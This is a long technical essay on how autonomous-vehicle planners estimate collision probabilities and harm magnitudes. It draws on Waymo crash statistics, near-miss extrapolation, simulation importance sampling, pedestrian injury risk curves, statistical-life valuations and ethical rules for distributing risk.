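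If a car changed lanes once every 10 kilometres, the patent's figures would imply more collisions from this manoeuvre alone than any of those groups had from all their driving. The car would match Jang's rate only if it made the manoeuvre once every 147 kilometres and never crashed in any other way. The pedestrian row also looks too high. At one lane change every 10 kilometres, its 0.001% probability implies 1.6 pedestrians hit per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is about 0.34 pedestrian-injury crashes per million miles.

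The figures are therefore not believable as probabilities for ordinary lane changes. They could still be right for the patent's scene, since a car might rarely need to pull out from behind a truck to see a traffic light. If all four probabilities were ten times too high, correcting them would raise the score from 22 to about 28, and the car would still change lanes. But checking the corrected ones would take ten times as many lane changes.

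### Pooling a fleet's records

A test car that drives 100,000 kilometres a year and makes one such lane change every 10 kilometres would need 30 years to make 300,000 of them. Ordinary passengers can judge even less from experience. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out that even 100 typical rides should now pass without a mistake. By the rule of three, 100 flawless rides show only that mistakes happen on fewer than 3% of rides.

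*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same mathematics to deaths. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, which seemed impractical. By June 2026, however, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

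Waymo still does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small to give a statistically significant result. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, three deaths instead of none would raise the required distance to about 710 million miles.

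There is enough data for less severe crashes. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
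| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 0.026 (0.010–0.053) | 0.34 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |

Every interval lies well below the human benchmark, but the intervals account only for random variation, and the benchmarks have errors too. For example, Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, still more than three times the upper end of Waymo's interval. The benchmarks also leave out freeways and do not adjust for the time of day.

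Waymo calculates these results itself, but from crash reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With roughly 50 million miles of data, the 95% interval for Waymo would be about 1.0 to 1.6.

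Small samples can mislead. In Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers because it had none.

| City | Million miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Only Los Angeles has a clear result. In Atlanta, the clean record is compatible with a rate higher than that of human drivers.

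Tesla's first safety report on its robotaxis raises the same problem. According to the Russian article *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), the cars had driven 5 million kilometres by 18 October 2026 without an injury crash or an airbag deployment. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance. Zero crashes is compatible with an expected number of up to three, so the data show a rate at least a quarter below Tesla's estimate for human drivers. The "seven times safer" in the headline refers to a different system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the company says has covered more than 16 billion kilometres.

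To estimate the rate in a city with little data, a statistician can combine the city's own record with the average for the whole fleet. Jang uses a standard insurance formula for this:

estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the distance driven in the city, and K depends on how much crash rates vary within and between cities. Jang's results imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin, with 7.3 million miles, has a Z of only 0.12, so its estimated crash rate is 6.1 per million miles rather than the observed 10.2.

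The method assumes that Austin resembles the other cities. If its streets are more dangerous for these cars, the estimate is too low. Cities do differ. When Jang predicted each of the four cities from the other three, models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than a single pooled rate. For Miami, which was not among the four, Jang's model gives a 95% interval from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. There is also reason to doubt the model's middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver, which are all below 1.2, because the lowest rate in the four cities was 2.9.

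### Why a good crash rate doesn't validate a table entry

Suppose a car makes one particular manoeuvre every 1,000 miles, and the software puts the probability of a collision at 0.001% when the true figure is 0.01%. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would have about 27 collisions from this manoeuvre instead of the predicted 3. At the rate Jang found, it would have about 1,500 crashes of all kinds. The extra 24 would be well within the normal random variation of that total, so the overall crash rate would not reveal the tenfold error in the table.

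Many of the crashes also have little to do with the planner's estimates. Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County that the Los Angeles Times counted for 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. The record contains only manoeuvres that the planner accepted. If the software overestimates the danger of a lane change and never makes it, more driving will not reveal the mistake. If it underestimates the danger, the car or another driver may still brake in time to prevent a crash. A planner with poor probability estimates can therefore have a low crash rate if it is cautious or reacts quickly.

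On Waymo's figures, the rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, but the rate of front-to-rear injury crashes was only 48% below it, and these made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The front-to-rear figure matters for the patent's table, where the vehicle from behind has the largest collision penalty. But it doesn't show how often a Waymo is hit from behind after changing lanes, because Waymo publishes miles driven rather than numbers of lane changes.

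*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. This doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. But the mix can't give the probability of a crash. If intersection crashes become rarer, rear-end crashes make up a larger share of the total even if the risk of a rear-end crash hasn't changed.

Koopman and Widen give a more extreme hypothetical example, in which automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90% but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The overall rate would be excellent, but the software's estimate of the risk at stop signs would be badly wrong.

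With enough cars, a company could check individual entries directly. At one lane change every 10 kilometres, 300,000 lane changes take about 3 million kilometres (1.9 million miles), and Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. The company would have to log the stated probability for every lane change, sort the records by situation and count the collisions in each group.

### Extrapolating from near misses

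Less serious events are more common, so they take less driving to measure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of low-severity events. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare extremes, uses near misses to estimate the probability of a collision.

Engineers record the smallest gap during each lane change, choose a threshold u, and fit a curve to the gaps below it. Let y be how far a gap falls short of the threshold. For a high enough threshold, the shortfalls approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. A collision is a shortfall of at least u, so

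P(collision) = P(gap < u) × (1 + ξu / β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β describes how quickly larger shortfalls become rarer, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−u/β).

Suppose that in 10,000 lane changes, 200 gaps are smaller than half a metre, with an average shortfall of 9.4 centimetres. If ξ is zero, β equals the average shortfall, and the collision probability is 2% × e^(−0.5/0.094), or about 0.01%. This estimate uses a third of the lane changes that the rule of three requires, and they don't all have to be collision-free.

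The estimated collision probability depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With 200 near misses, the estimate of ξ is uncertain by about 0.14 either way. With β unchanged, the collision probability would be about 0.0001% at −0.14 and about 0.04% at +0.14. Engineers would need many more near misses, or a threshold closer to an actual collision, to narrow this range.

Estimating collision rates from near misses assumes that collisions are more extreme near misses, and a larger sample would not make that assumption true. Near misses are informative when the car usually detects a truck but occasionally comes too close to it. If the car fails to detect a motorcycle at all, there may be no near miss before the collision, and a system that measures gaps with the same sensors may not record any close passes that do occur.

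The ratio of severe to mild crashes can differ from one kind of driver to another, as Waymo's crash counts show. In the human benchmarks, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. There were three, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. Extrapolating from the human ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, but it could underestimate another system's. Koopman and Widen also question how well the rates of milder crashes can predict deaths.

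### Oversampling rare cases in simulation

Simulated collisions hurt nobody, but they are as rare as real ones if the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. The test consisted of about 6,000 simulated runs and took 936 hours. If the planner had crashed at the rate Jang found for Waymo, 5.6 times per million miles, the same computers would have needed about 80 years to produce as many crashes.

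Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The simulator draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality, and each result counts for less to compensate:

p = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and I is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The true probability of the simulated case xᵢ is f(xᵢ), and g(xᵢ) is the probability that the simulator draws it.

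Suppose a truck swerves during one lane change in 1,000, and a tenth of the swerves cause a collision. The true collision probability is 0.01%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no collision. If the simulator makes the truck swerve in half the runs, there will be about 50 collisions, each weighted by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is 0.01%. Its typical error is about 14%, and ordinary simulation would need about half a million runs to be as accurate.

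In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2017), Zhao, Lam and colleagues used importance sampling to simulate vehicles cutting in front of an automated car, based on lane changes recorded in Michigan. They report that it reduced the simulated driving needed by a factor of about 2,000 to 20,000.

This makes the calculation faster, but the result depends on the accuracy of f. If trucks swerve once in 500 lane changes, the true collision probability is twice the estimate, and more runs won't correct the error. The estimate also omits any risk the simulator leaves out. *TeraSim* gave the planner the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so its crash rate includes no sensor errors. The paper compares that rate with 1.86 crashes per million miles for human drivers, which makes Autoware about 2,000 times worse.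 The human figure appears to count each crash once, however many vehicles it involves. Against the US average of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the ratio would be about 1,300.

### Which data still count after an update

All these methods use past data, but a software update can change the probability that engineers are trying to measure. Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in risk, unlike the slow change in a population of human drivers. If the old data no longer apply, engineers using the rule of three have to start counting again from zero.

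Engineers could instead count each old lane change as a fraction a of a new one. With no collisions in either set, the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n_new + a × n_old)

Suppose there were 30,000 clean lane changes before an update and 5,000 after it.

| Weight of the old data (a) | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% |
| 0.5 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.038% |
| 0 | 0.06% |

The record supports the patent's 0.01% figure for the truck only if each old lane change counts as at least 0.83 of a new one. Because the record contains no collisions, we can't use it to determine whether that weighting is justified.

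Jang tries to estimate the effect of updates by letting the crash rate vary by software version. In the fitted model, a typical difference between versions changes the rate by a factor of about 2.8, compared with about 1.5 for a typical difference between cities. This estimate is weak because the data contain only three versions, and the miles must be divided among them using figures that Waymo published by city. If the version that drove most of the miles is assigned too few of them, its crash rate will seem too high.

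Waymo's public comparison mostly pools all the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, across software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but it doesn't establish that the newest release is as safe as the average of its predecessors. For that, Waymo relies on a separate assessment of each release before deployment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro, 2023) describes the company's approach as a structured argument backed by several kinds of evidence, which Waymo reviews again when it enters a new city or adds a new vehicle.

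For a single row of the risk table, engineers can keep some of the data from before a software update. Data on how often trucks swerve at traffic lights remain useful because the rate depends mainly on truck drivers, unless the car's new behaviour changes how they react. But an update to the car's detector makes the old count of missed trucks doubtful. Engineers could get a new count by running the new detector on old sensor recordings. They can't test a new planner this way, because the drivers in a recording won't respond to a lane change that the car never made.

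## How the magnitude of harm is set

Even a perfectly estimated collision probability supplies only half of a risk penalty. The other half is the magnitude, and a figure such as the patent's 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian hides two steps. One is a prediction of how badly the collision would injure somebody. The other is a judgement about how much that injury counts against a dented door, a missed turn or an injury to someone else. With both steps written out, the magnitude of a collision at speed v is

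m(v) = P₁(v) × h₁ + P₂(v) × h₂ + … + Pₙ(v) × hₙ

Each P is the probability of one level of injury if the collision happens, and each h is the weight given to that level.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, considers the outcomes and their probabilities to be the most technically complex part of a risk calculation, and severity the most morally difficult. But estimating severity is partly technical too, because researchers have spent decades measuring what happens to people in crashes at different speeds.

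### Impact speed and change of velocity

For pedestrians, researchers usually describe a crash by its impact speed, which is the car's speed when it touches the person. For people inside a vehicle, the more useful measure is the change of velocity, or delta-v, which is how much their own vehicle speeds up or slows down in the crash. If two vehicles collide in a straight line and move off together, the change for the first one is

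Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. The European Commission notes that a heavy goods vehicle can easily have 20 times the mass of a car. If the two collide at a closing speed of 30 km/h, the car's velocity changes by 28.6 km/h and the truck's by only 1.4 km/h. In a collision between two equal cars, both would change by 15 km/h.

The patent nevertheless gives the truck the lowest magnitude of its four collisions, 5,000, compared with 20,000 for an oncoming vehicle. This may be reasonable, since the truck has stopped at the light and could only be moving slowly, but the table gives no speeds. The patent gives a collision from behind half the magnitude of one with an oncoming vehicle, and injury data support ranking it lower. *TARGET setting for high severity collisions* puts the safe limit for closing speed between passenger vehicles at 99 km/h in a frontal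 collision and 126 km/h in a rear-end collision. Its limit for a pedestrian is an impact speed of 34 km/h.

### The injury risk curve

Researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal). A person's overall grade, the MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury. An injury risk curve gives the probability of a stated injury, such as MAIS 3 or higher, at each impact speed. Most of these curves have the logistic form:

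P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

The parameter b sets how steeply the risk rises with speed, and the risk reaches 50% at a speed of −a/b.

In *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, Rosén and Sander restate their 2009 curve for a pedestrian's risk of death at a given impact speed. They fitted it to 490 German crashes between 1999 and 2007 in which the front of a passenger car hit a pedestrian aged 15 or older. Thirty-six of the pedestrians died. The risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h. At 50 km/h, this is 1 / (1 + e^2.4), or 8.3%.

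Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted curves to 202 more recent American crashes. Their formula also includes the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the hood's front edge, and the table uses the sample average for each.

| Impact speed | Risk of death, German curve | Risk of death, US curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5% | 0.8% |
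| 50 km/h | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 75 km/h | 46% | 66% |

The two curves are close at 50 km/h and far apart at 75 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's published thresholds are slightly lower than the ones their formula gives. For example, they list a 10% risk of death at 50.3 km/h, but the formula gives about 51.6 km/h.

Serious injuries are common at much lower speeds. In the American data, the risk of death or an injury of MAIS 3 or higher reaches 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. Autoliv, a maker of seat belts and airbags, reports a similar result from its own researchers. If society accepts a 10% risk of serious injury, they put the safe speed limit at 25 km/h where cars encounter pedestrians and 55 km/h for head-on collisions between cars.

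### Why early curves overstated the risk

Earlier studies estimated a 40% to 90% risk of death at 50 km/h. Rosén and Sander trace the difference mainly to sampling. Investigators are more likely to hear about a fatal crash than one that causes only a bruise, so severe crashes made up too much of the data.

Suppose cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at about 50 km/h and 100 of them die. If investigators record 90% of the deaths but only 10% of the survivors, their database contains 90 deaths and 90 survivors, and the risk of death appears to be 50% instead of 10%. To correct this, they can weight each case by the inverse of its chance of being recorded. Each death then counts as 1/0.9 cases and each survivor as 1/0.1, which restores the 100 deaths and 900 survivors.

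The odds of death in the data are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two recording rates. On the German curve, a ratio of 9 would raise the estimated risk at 50 km/h from 8.3% to 45%, which is within the range of the early estimates. It would also shift the whole curve about 24 km/h toward lower speeds, so half of pedestrians would appear to die at 52 km/h instead of 77.

Researchers rarely know the recording rates, so they estimate weights from national statistics. Monfort and Mueller especially needed weights because one of their two databases deliberately oversamples severe crashes. For each injury level, they divided that level's share of police-reported crashes nationwide by its share of their sample, and used the ratio as the weight.

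Police reports also miss many mild injuries. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) adjusts its French data for this. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, go further for car occupants by adding an estimated number of crashes without any injury.

The right correction depends on which contacts the planner's probability covers. If the software estimates the chance of any contact with a pedestrian, the curve has to cover every contact too. Suppose only half of all contacts at 50 km/h reach the database, and the other half are harmless. The risk of death per contact is then about 4%, and a planner that used 8.3% would about double the risk.

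Errors in the recorded speeds distort the curve differently. Investigators calculated about 85% of the German impact speeds from the braking distance and an estimated deceleration. Rosén and Sander added further random errors to these speeds, observed how the curve changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the curve without errors. They found that random errors flatten the curve. The curve should be reliable up to 50 km/h, but at higher speeds the true risk may be somewhat higher, so the 46% risk at 75 km/h could be too low.

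### What a fixed pedestrian magnitude leaves out

The patent assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to every collision with a pedestrian. The table, calculated with Monfort and Mueller's formula, shows how much the risk of death varies among these collisions.

| Impact speed | Pedestrian's age | Height of hood edge | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 42 (average) | 85 cm (average) | 8.4% |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 85 cm | 5.1% |
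| 50 km/h | 75 | 85 cm | 20% |
| 50 km/h | 42 | 75 cm (typical car) | 5.3% |
| 50 km/h | 42 | 109 cm (typical pickup) | 22% |
| 30 km/h | 25 | 75 cm | 0.3% |
| 75 km/h | 75 | 109 cm | 94% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 330. The effects of age and hood height on deaths are uncertain, because neither was statistically significant in a sample of 202 crashes. The evidence is stronger for serious injuries. At 56 km/h, the risk of a serious or fatal injury was 52% at the hood height of a typical car and 91% at that of a typical pickup. At 24 km/h, the risks were 9% and 11%.

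A planner already has the car's speed, and its engineers know the hood height, so the magnitude can include both. Leaving them out matters most when a collision is hard to avoid. On the German curve, braking from 80 to 60 km/h before impact lowers the risk of death from 57% to 18%. With a fixed magnitude, this braking would reduce the risk penalty only if it also made the collision less likely.

Some planners instead make the penalty proportional to the square of the speed, as kinetic energy is. An increase from 30 to 75 km/h then multiplies the penalty by about 6, while the German curve multiplies the risk of death by about 31. The French study also found that squared speed fits the data better, but it uses the square inside an exponential function, so the risk is not proportional to the square.

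A fixed magnitude of harm is least accurate at the speeds at which cars drive through towns. The AAA Foundation used data from American crashes from 1994 to 1998 and found that the average risk of severe injury rises from 10% at 16 miles per hour (26 km/h) to 90% at 46 miles per hour (74 km/h).

### Turning injuries into one number

An injury risk curve gives a probability for each level of injury, but the planner needs a single number. Governments face the same problem when they decide whether a safer junction is worth its cost, and many use the value of a statistical life. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to reduce their risk of death by one in a million, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this value for analyses with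 a base year of 2025.

The department values injuries as fractions of a death. The last column converts them to the patent's scale, with one death set to 100,000.

| Injury level | Fraction of a death | Value | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 0.003 | $43,000 | 300 |
| 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $670,000 | 4,700 |
| 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1.5 million | 10,500 |
| 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3.8 million | 26,600 |
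| 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8.4 million | 59,300 |
| 6 (death) | 1 | $14.2 million | 100,000 |

On this scale, the patent's 5,000 for being hit by the truck equals about one moderate injury, and its 10,000 for being hit from behind equals about one serious injury. These are believable averages for collisions at moderate speed, although Teller and Lombrozo don't say they derived them this way.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, rates severity in four classes instead of money, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Engineers combine the class with ratings for how often a situation occurs and how well people could control it to determine how rigorously they have to develop a component. The standard suggests S2 when the chance of an injury of level 3 or higher exceeds 10%, and S3 when the chance of an injury of level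 5 or higher exceeds 10%. On Monfort and Mueller's curves, hitting a pedestrian would reach S2 at about 24 km/h and, if all deaths count as level 5 or higher, S3 by about 50 km/h. S3 also covers every more severe collision, including one that is certain to kill. The classes only rank harms, so someone has to assign S3 a number before a planner can multiply it by a probability.

Insurance claims provide real costs for ordinary crashes, including minor ones that injury databases miss, but they measure severe harm poorly. If a policy pays at most $50,000 per injured person, a death costs the insurer about 0.35% of the value the government assigns to preventing one. Claims also compensate for lost earnings, so a collision with a well-paid pedestrian costs more than the same collision with a poor one.

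Engineers can also infer magnitudes from how people drive, by searching for the values that would make the recorded paths the best choice. But they can infer only the product of probability and magnitude from behaviour. Suppose a driver won't lose ten seconds to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody. If time is worth $24 an hour, ten seconds cost about 7 cents, and the driver appears to value a life at less than $670,000. But if the driver believed the chance was 1 in 100 million, the limit is $6.7 million, and using the first figure would build the driver's misjudgement of the risk into the car.

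Researchers can survey people about the harm directly, but a company may be wrong to use the answers. In the paper on the duty to act, Goodall cites a survey in which people gave lower values to the lives of older pedestrians. Using these values in a car would violate a professional code for engineers that forbids age discrimination.

### What the patent's 100,000 implies

If 100,000 units stand for one death, valued at $14.2 million, each unit in the patent's table is worth $142. Full knowledge of the traffic light, at 100 units, is then worth $14,200, and the improved view from the left-hand lane is worth $4,260. Missing the right turn costs $7,100.

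These prices are absurd, but hitting a pedestrian doesn't always kill. Monfort and Mueller's curves and the department's fractions together give the expected harm at a stated speed. At 50 km/h, an average pedestrian has an 8.4% risk of death, a 46.5% chance of surviving with an injury of level 3 or higher, and a 23.4% chance of a level 2 injury. Counting the other 21.7% as minor injuries, and all the surviving injuries of level 3 or higher at the lowest fraction, 0.105, the expected harm is

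0.084 + 0.465 × 0.105 + 0.234 × 0.047 + 0.217 × 0.003 = 0.144 deaths

This is worth about $2 million. The real figure would be higher, because some survivors have injuries of level 4 or 5.

| What 100,000 stands for | Expected harm in deaths | One unit | Full knowledge of the light | Missed turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain death | 1 | $142 | $14,200 | $7,100 |
| Impact at 75 km/h | 0.69 | $98 | $9,800 | $4,900 |
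| Impact at 50 km/h | 0.14 | $20 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Impact at 30 km/h | 0.037 | $5.30 | $530 | $270 |

Even at 30 km/h, the table puts the cost of a missed turn at $270. Suppose a missed turn delays the passengers by five minutes, which costs $2 if their time is valued at $24 an hour. If the missed turn keeps its magnitude of 50, one unit of magnitude is worth 4 cents, and hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h should have a magnitude of about 51 million, roughly 500 times the patent's figure.

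With that magnitude and the rest of the table unchanged, a car going straight should change lanes only if the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below about 1 in 4 million, compared with 1 in 7,700 under the original table. Engineers would need about 12 million lane changes without hitting a pedestrian to show that the chance is low enough, so a more realistic magnitude also makes the probability much harder to verify.

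### Whose harm counts, and how much

The patent adds up the penalties for everyone, which amounts to minimising total expected harm. The main argument for this rule is that, if the estimates are right, no other rule would lead to less harm overall. A person who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian would also have a reason to prefer it.

Goodall objects that minimising total harm ignores how the danger arose. When the distracted driver approaches from behind, a car following this rule would stay where it was and absorb the impact, even if this paralysed its passenger, because the pedestrian's death would be worse. Goodall argues that most people would find this unacceptable because the passenger did nothing wrong. The rule can also penalise people for protecting themselves, since a car choosing between two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet.

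Total risk can be low even when the risk to one person is high, and a limit on each person's risk prevents this. Goodall cites radiation protection guidelines, which reduce the overall dose but also cap each individual's dose. The cap can't be zero. Goodall observes that a car with a strict rule against harming anyone might never leave the driveway, because entering traffic always carries some risk.

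Suppose a car can choose between two ways of passing a junction. The table gives the expected deaths per million passes.

| Plan | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Plan A has the lower total, but a limit of 0.8 per person would rule it out. A planner that gave priority to the person at greatest risk would also choose B, as would one that tried only to make the risks equal. Equality alone is a strange aim, though, because it would also favour a third plan in which everyone had a risk of 1.0, which is worse than A for two people and better for nobody.

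Giving extra weight to vulnerable road users can also change which plan the car chooses. If harm to the pedestrian counts more than 1.6 times as much as harm to the others, plan B has the lower weighted total. Supporters can argue that a pedestrian gains nothing from the car's trip and puts almost nobody else in danger. Fragility is a weaker reason because the injury risk curve already includes it, so extra weight would count it twice.

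In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition in an unavoidable accident. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justified. Under the rules, people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.

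These rules exclude the age-based values from the survey. They also limit how far a planner may use the injury data. At 50 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 25-year-old a 5% risk of death and a 75-year-old a 20% risk. A planner that gave both lives equal weight but used age to predict risk would steer towards the younger person if it had to hit one of them, so it would still distinguish by age. An engineer can avoid this by using the average risk for all adults, though this makes the prediction less accurate.

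Goodall also discusses letting owners choose their car's moral principles. Most buyers would probably keep the standard setting, so the manufacturer would still choose for them. Manufacturers also have a reason to protect their own customers first, and Goodall warns that such favoritism would be difficult to prove from complex software.

### Planners that distribute risk

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several of these positions in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Their planner scores each candidate path on five principles: low total risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility for creating the danger, and a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios and argue that it distributes risk fairly among road users.

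Combining the principles still requires choosing between them. If a planner added the highest individual risk, multiplied by a weight, to the total risk, it would choose plan A in the example above at any weight below 0.6 and plan B at any weight above 0.6. No simulation can determine which weight is right. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published response to Geisslinger's paper that makes a related criticism, that some of the principles can directly oppose each other.

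In their 2026 study of collective risk, Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the automated car's perspective, although the same collision can be much worse for the other party. The two parties' uncertainty can also differ. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have exact positions for both vehicles, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

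They therefore compared three versions of a planner. The egoistic version minimises the risk calculated from the car's perspective, the altruistic version minimises the risk calculated from the perspectives of the other road users, and the collective version minimises the average of the two. They ran each version in 683 simulated scenarios, including T-junctions, merging and highway driving. The egoistic version ran once in each scenario. The other two ran three times each, with low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the car would do next.

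The collective version reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic version, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. The altruistic version had the highest collective risk of the three because it moved so much of the risk onto the automated car.

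As expected, the collective version did better on collective risk, which is the quantity it minimises. The simulations also measured risk with the planner's own formula, so they don't show how many injuries the collective version would prevent. The size of the trade-off between passengers and the people around them is more informative. If it holds on real roads, passengers would accept a modest increase in risk in return for a larger percentage reduction for everyone else nearby.

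The study's treatment of uncertainty is harder to interpret. A collision has only one true probability, which doesn't depend on who is watching. When another driver can't predict what the car will do, that probability rises only if the driver reacts badly or too late as a result. Otherwise, the added risk is closer to a measure of how alarming the car's behaviour looks. Frightening people may be a good reason to drive differently, but it belongs in its own row of a risk table, with its own magnitude. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the uncertainty levels by hand, because models of how other road users predict an automated car are still at an early stage.

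### Which part data can correct

Crash data can correct the predicted injuries. Early curves gave a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h a 40% to 90% risk of death, but the newer figure is about 10%. Switching from one of those curves to the newer figure would reduce the expected deaths per collision at that speed by a factor of four to nine, which would lower the magnitude assigned to hitting a pedestrian and make the car less cautious. An engineer who wants to keep the extra caution can add an explicit safety factor that others can see and dispute. Data can also correct the predicted damage to objects, such as the utility pole to which Waymo's software gave too low a damage score.

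The value of a statistical life is partly a measurement, because it depends on what people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid small risks. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has since risen by 56% as prices and real incomes have grown. But using one national average for everybody is a choice, because the same kinds of data could support different values for rich and poor people, or for young and old.

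Data can show the effects of each choice of weight or limit, such as how many more passengers would be hurt for each pedestrian spared, but not whether a pedestrian's injury should count 1.6 times as much as a passenger's or whether 0.8 expected deaths per million passes is too high a risk for one person.

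## How estimation errors become unsafe or timid driving

Errors in a risk estimate do harm only once a planner acts on them. The car may carry out a dangerous plan if an error makes it look safe, or wait, creep forward or brake unnecessarily if safe plans look dangerous. Overstating the uncertainty can make a car bolder as well as more timid. Even when estimates are right on average, a planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk is underestimated.

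### Overconfidence

Suppose a planner rejects every plan with a collision probability above 1%, and calculates that probability with the one-sided formula Φ(−g/σ), where g is the gap and σ is the reported spread. The planner then requires a gap of at least 2.33σ.

| Reported spread | True spread | Gap the planner requires | True collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.70 m | 1% |
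| 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.35 m | 12% |
| 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 1.40 m | 0.0002% |

Halving the reported spread multiplies the true risk by twelve, while doubling it uses an extra 70 centimetres of road. The planner's own log would show no violation whether the spread was halved, doubled or correct, because the planner checks its limit against its own estimate.

Some planners ignore uncertainty altogether, which is the extreme form of overconfidence. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-way junction without traffic lights. A planner that treated the other vehicle's predicted path as certain collided in 36% of trials. One with a chance constraint collided in 10%, and their own planner collided in none.

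### Freezing

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the opposite failure the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*. A robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

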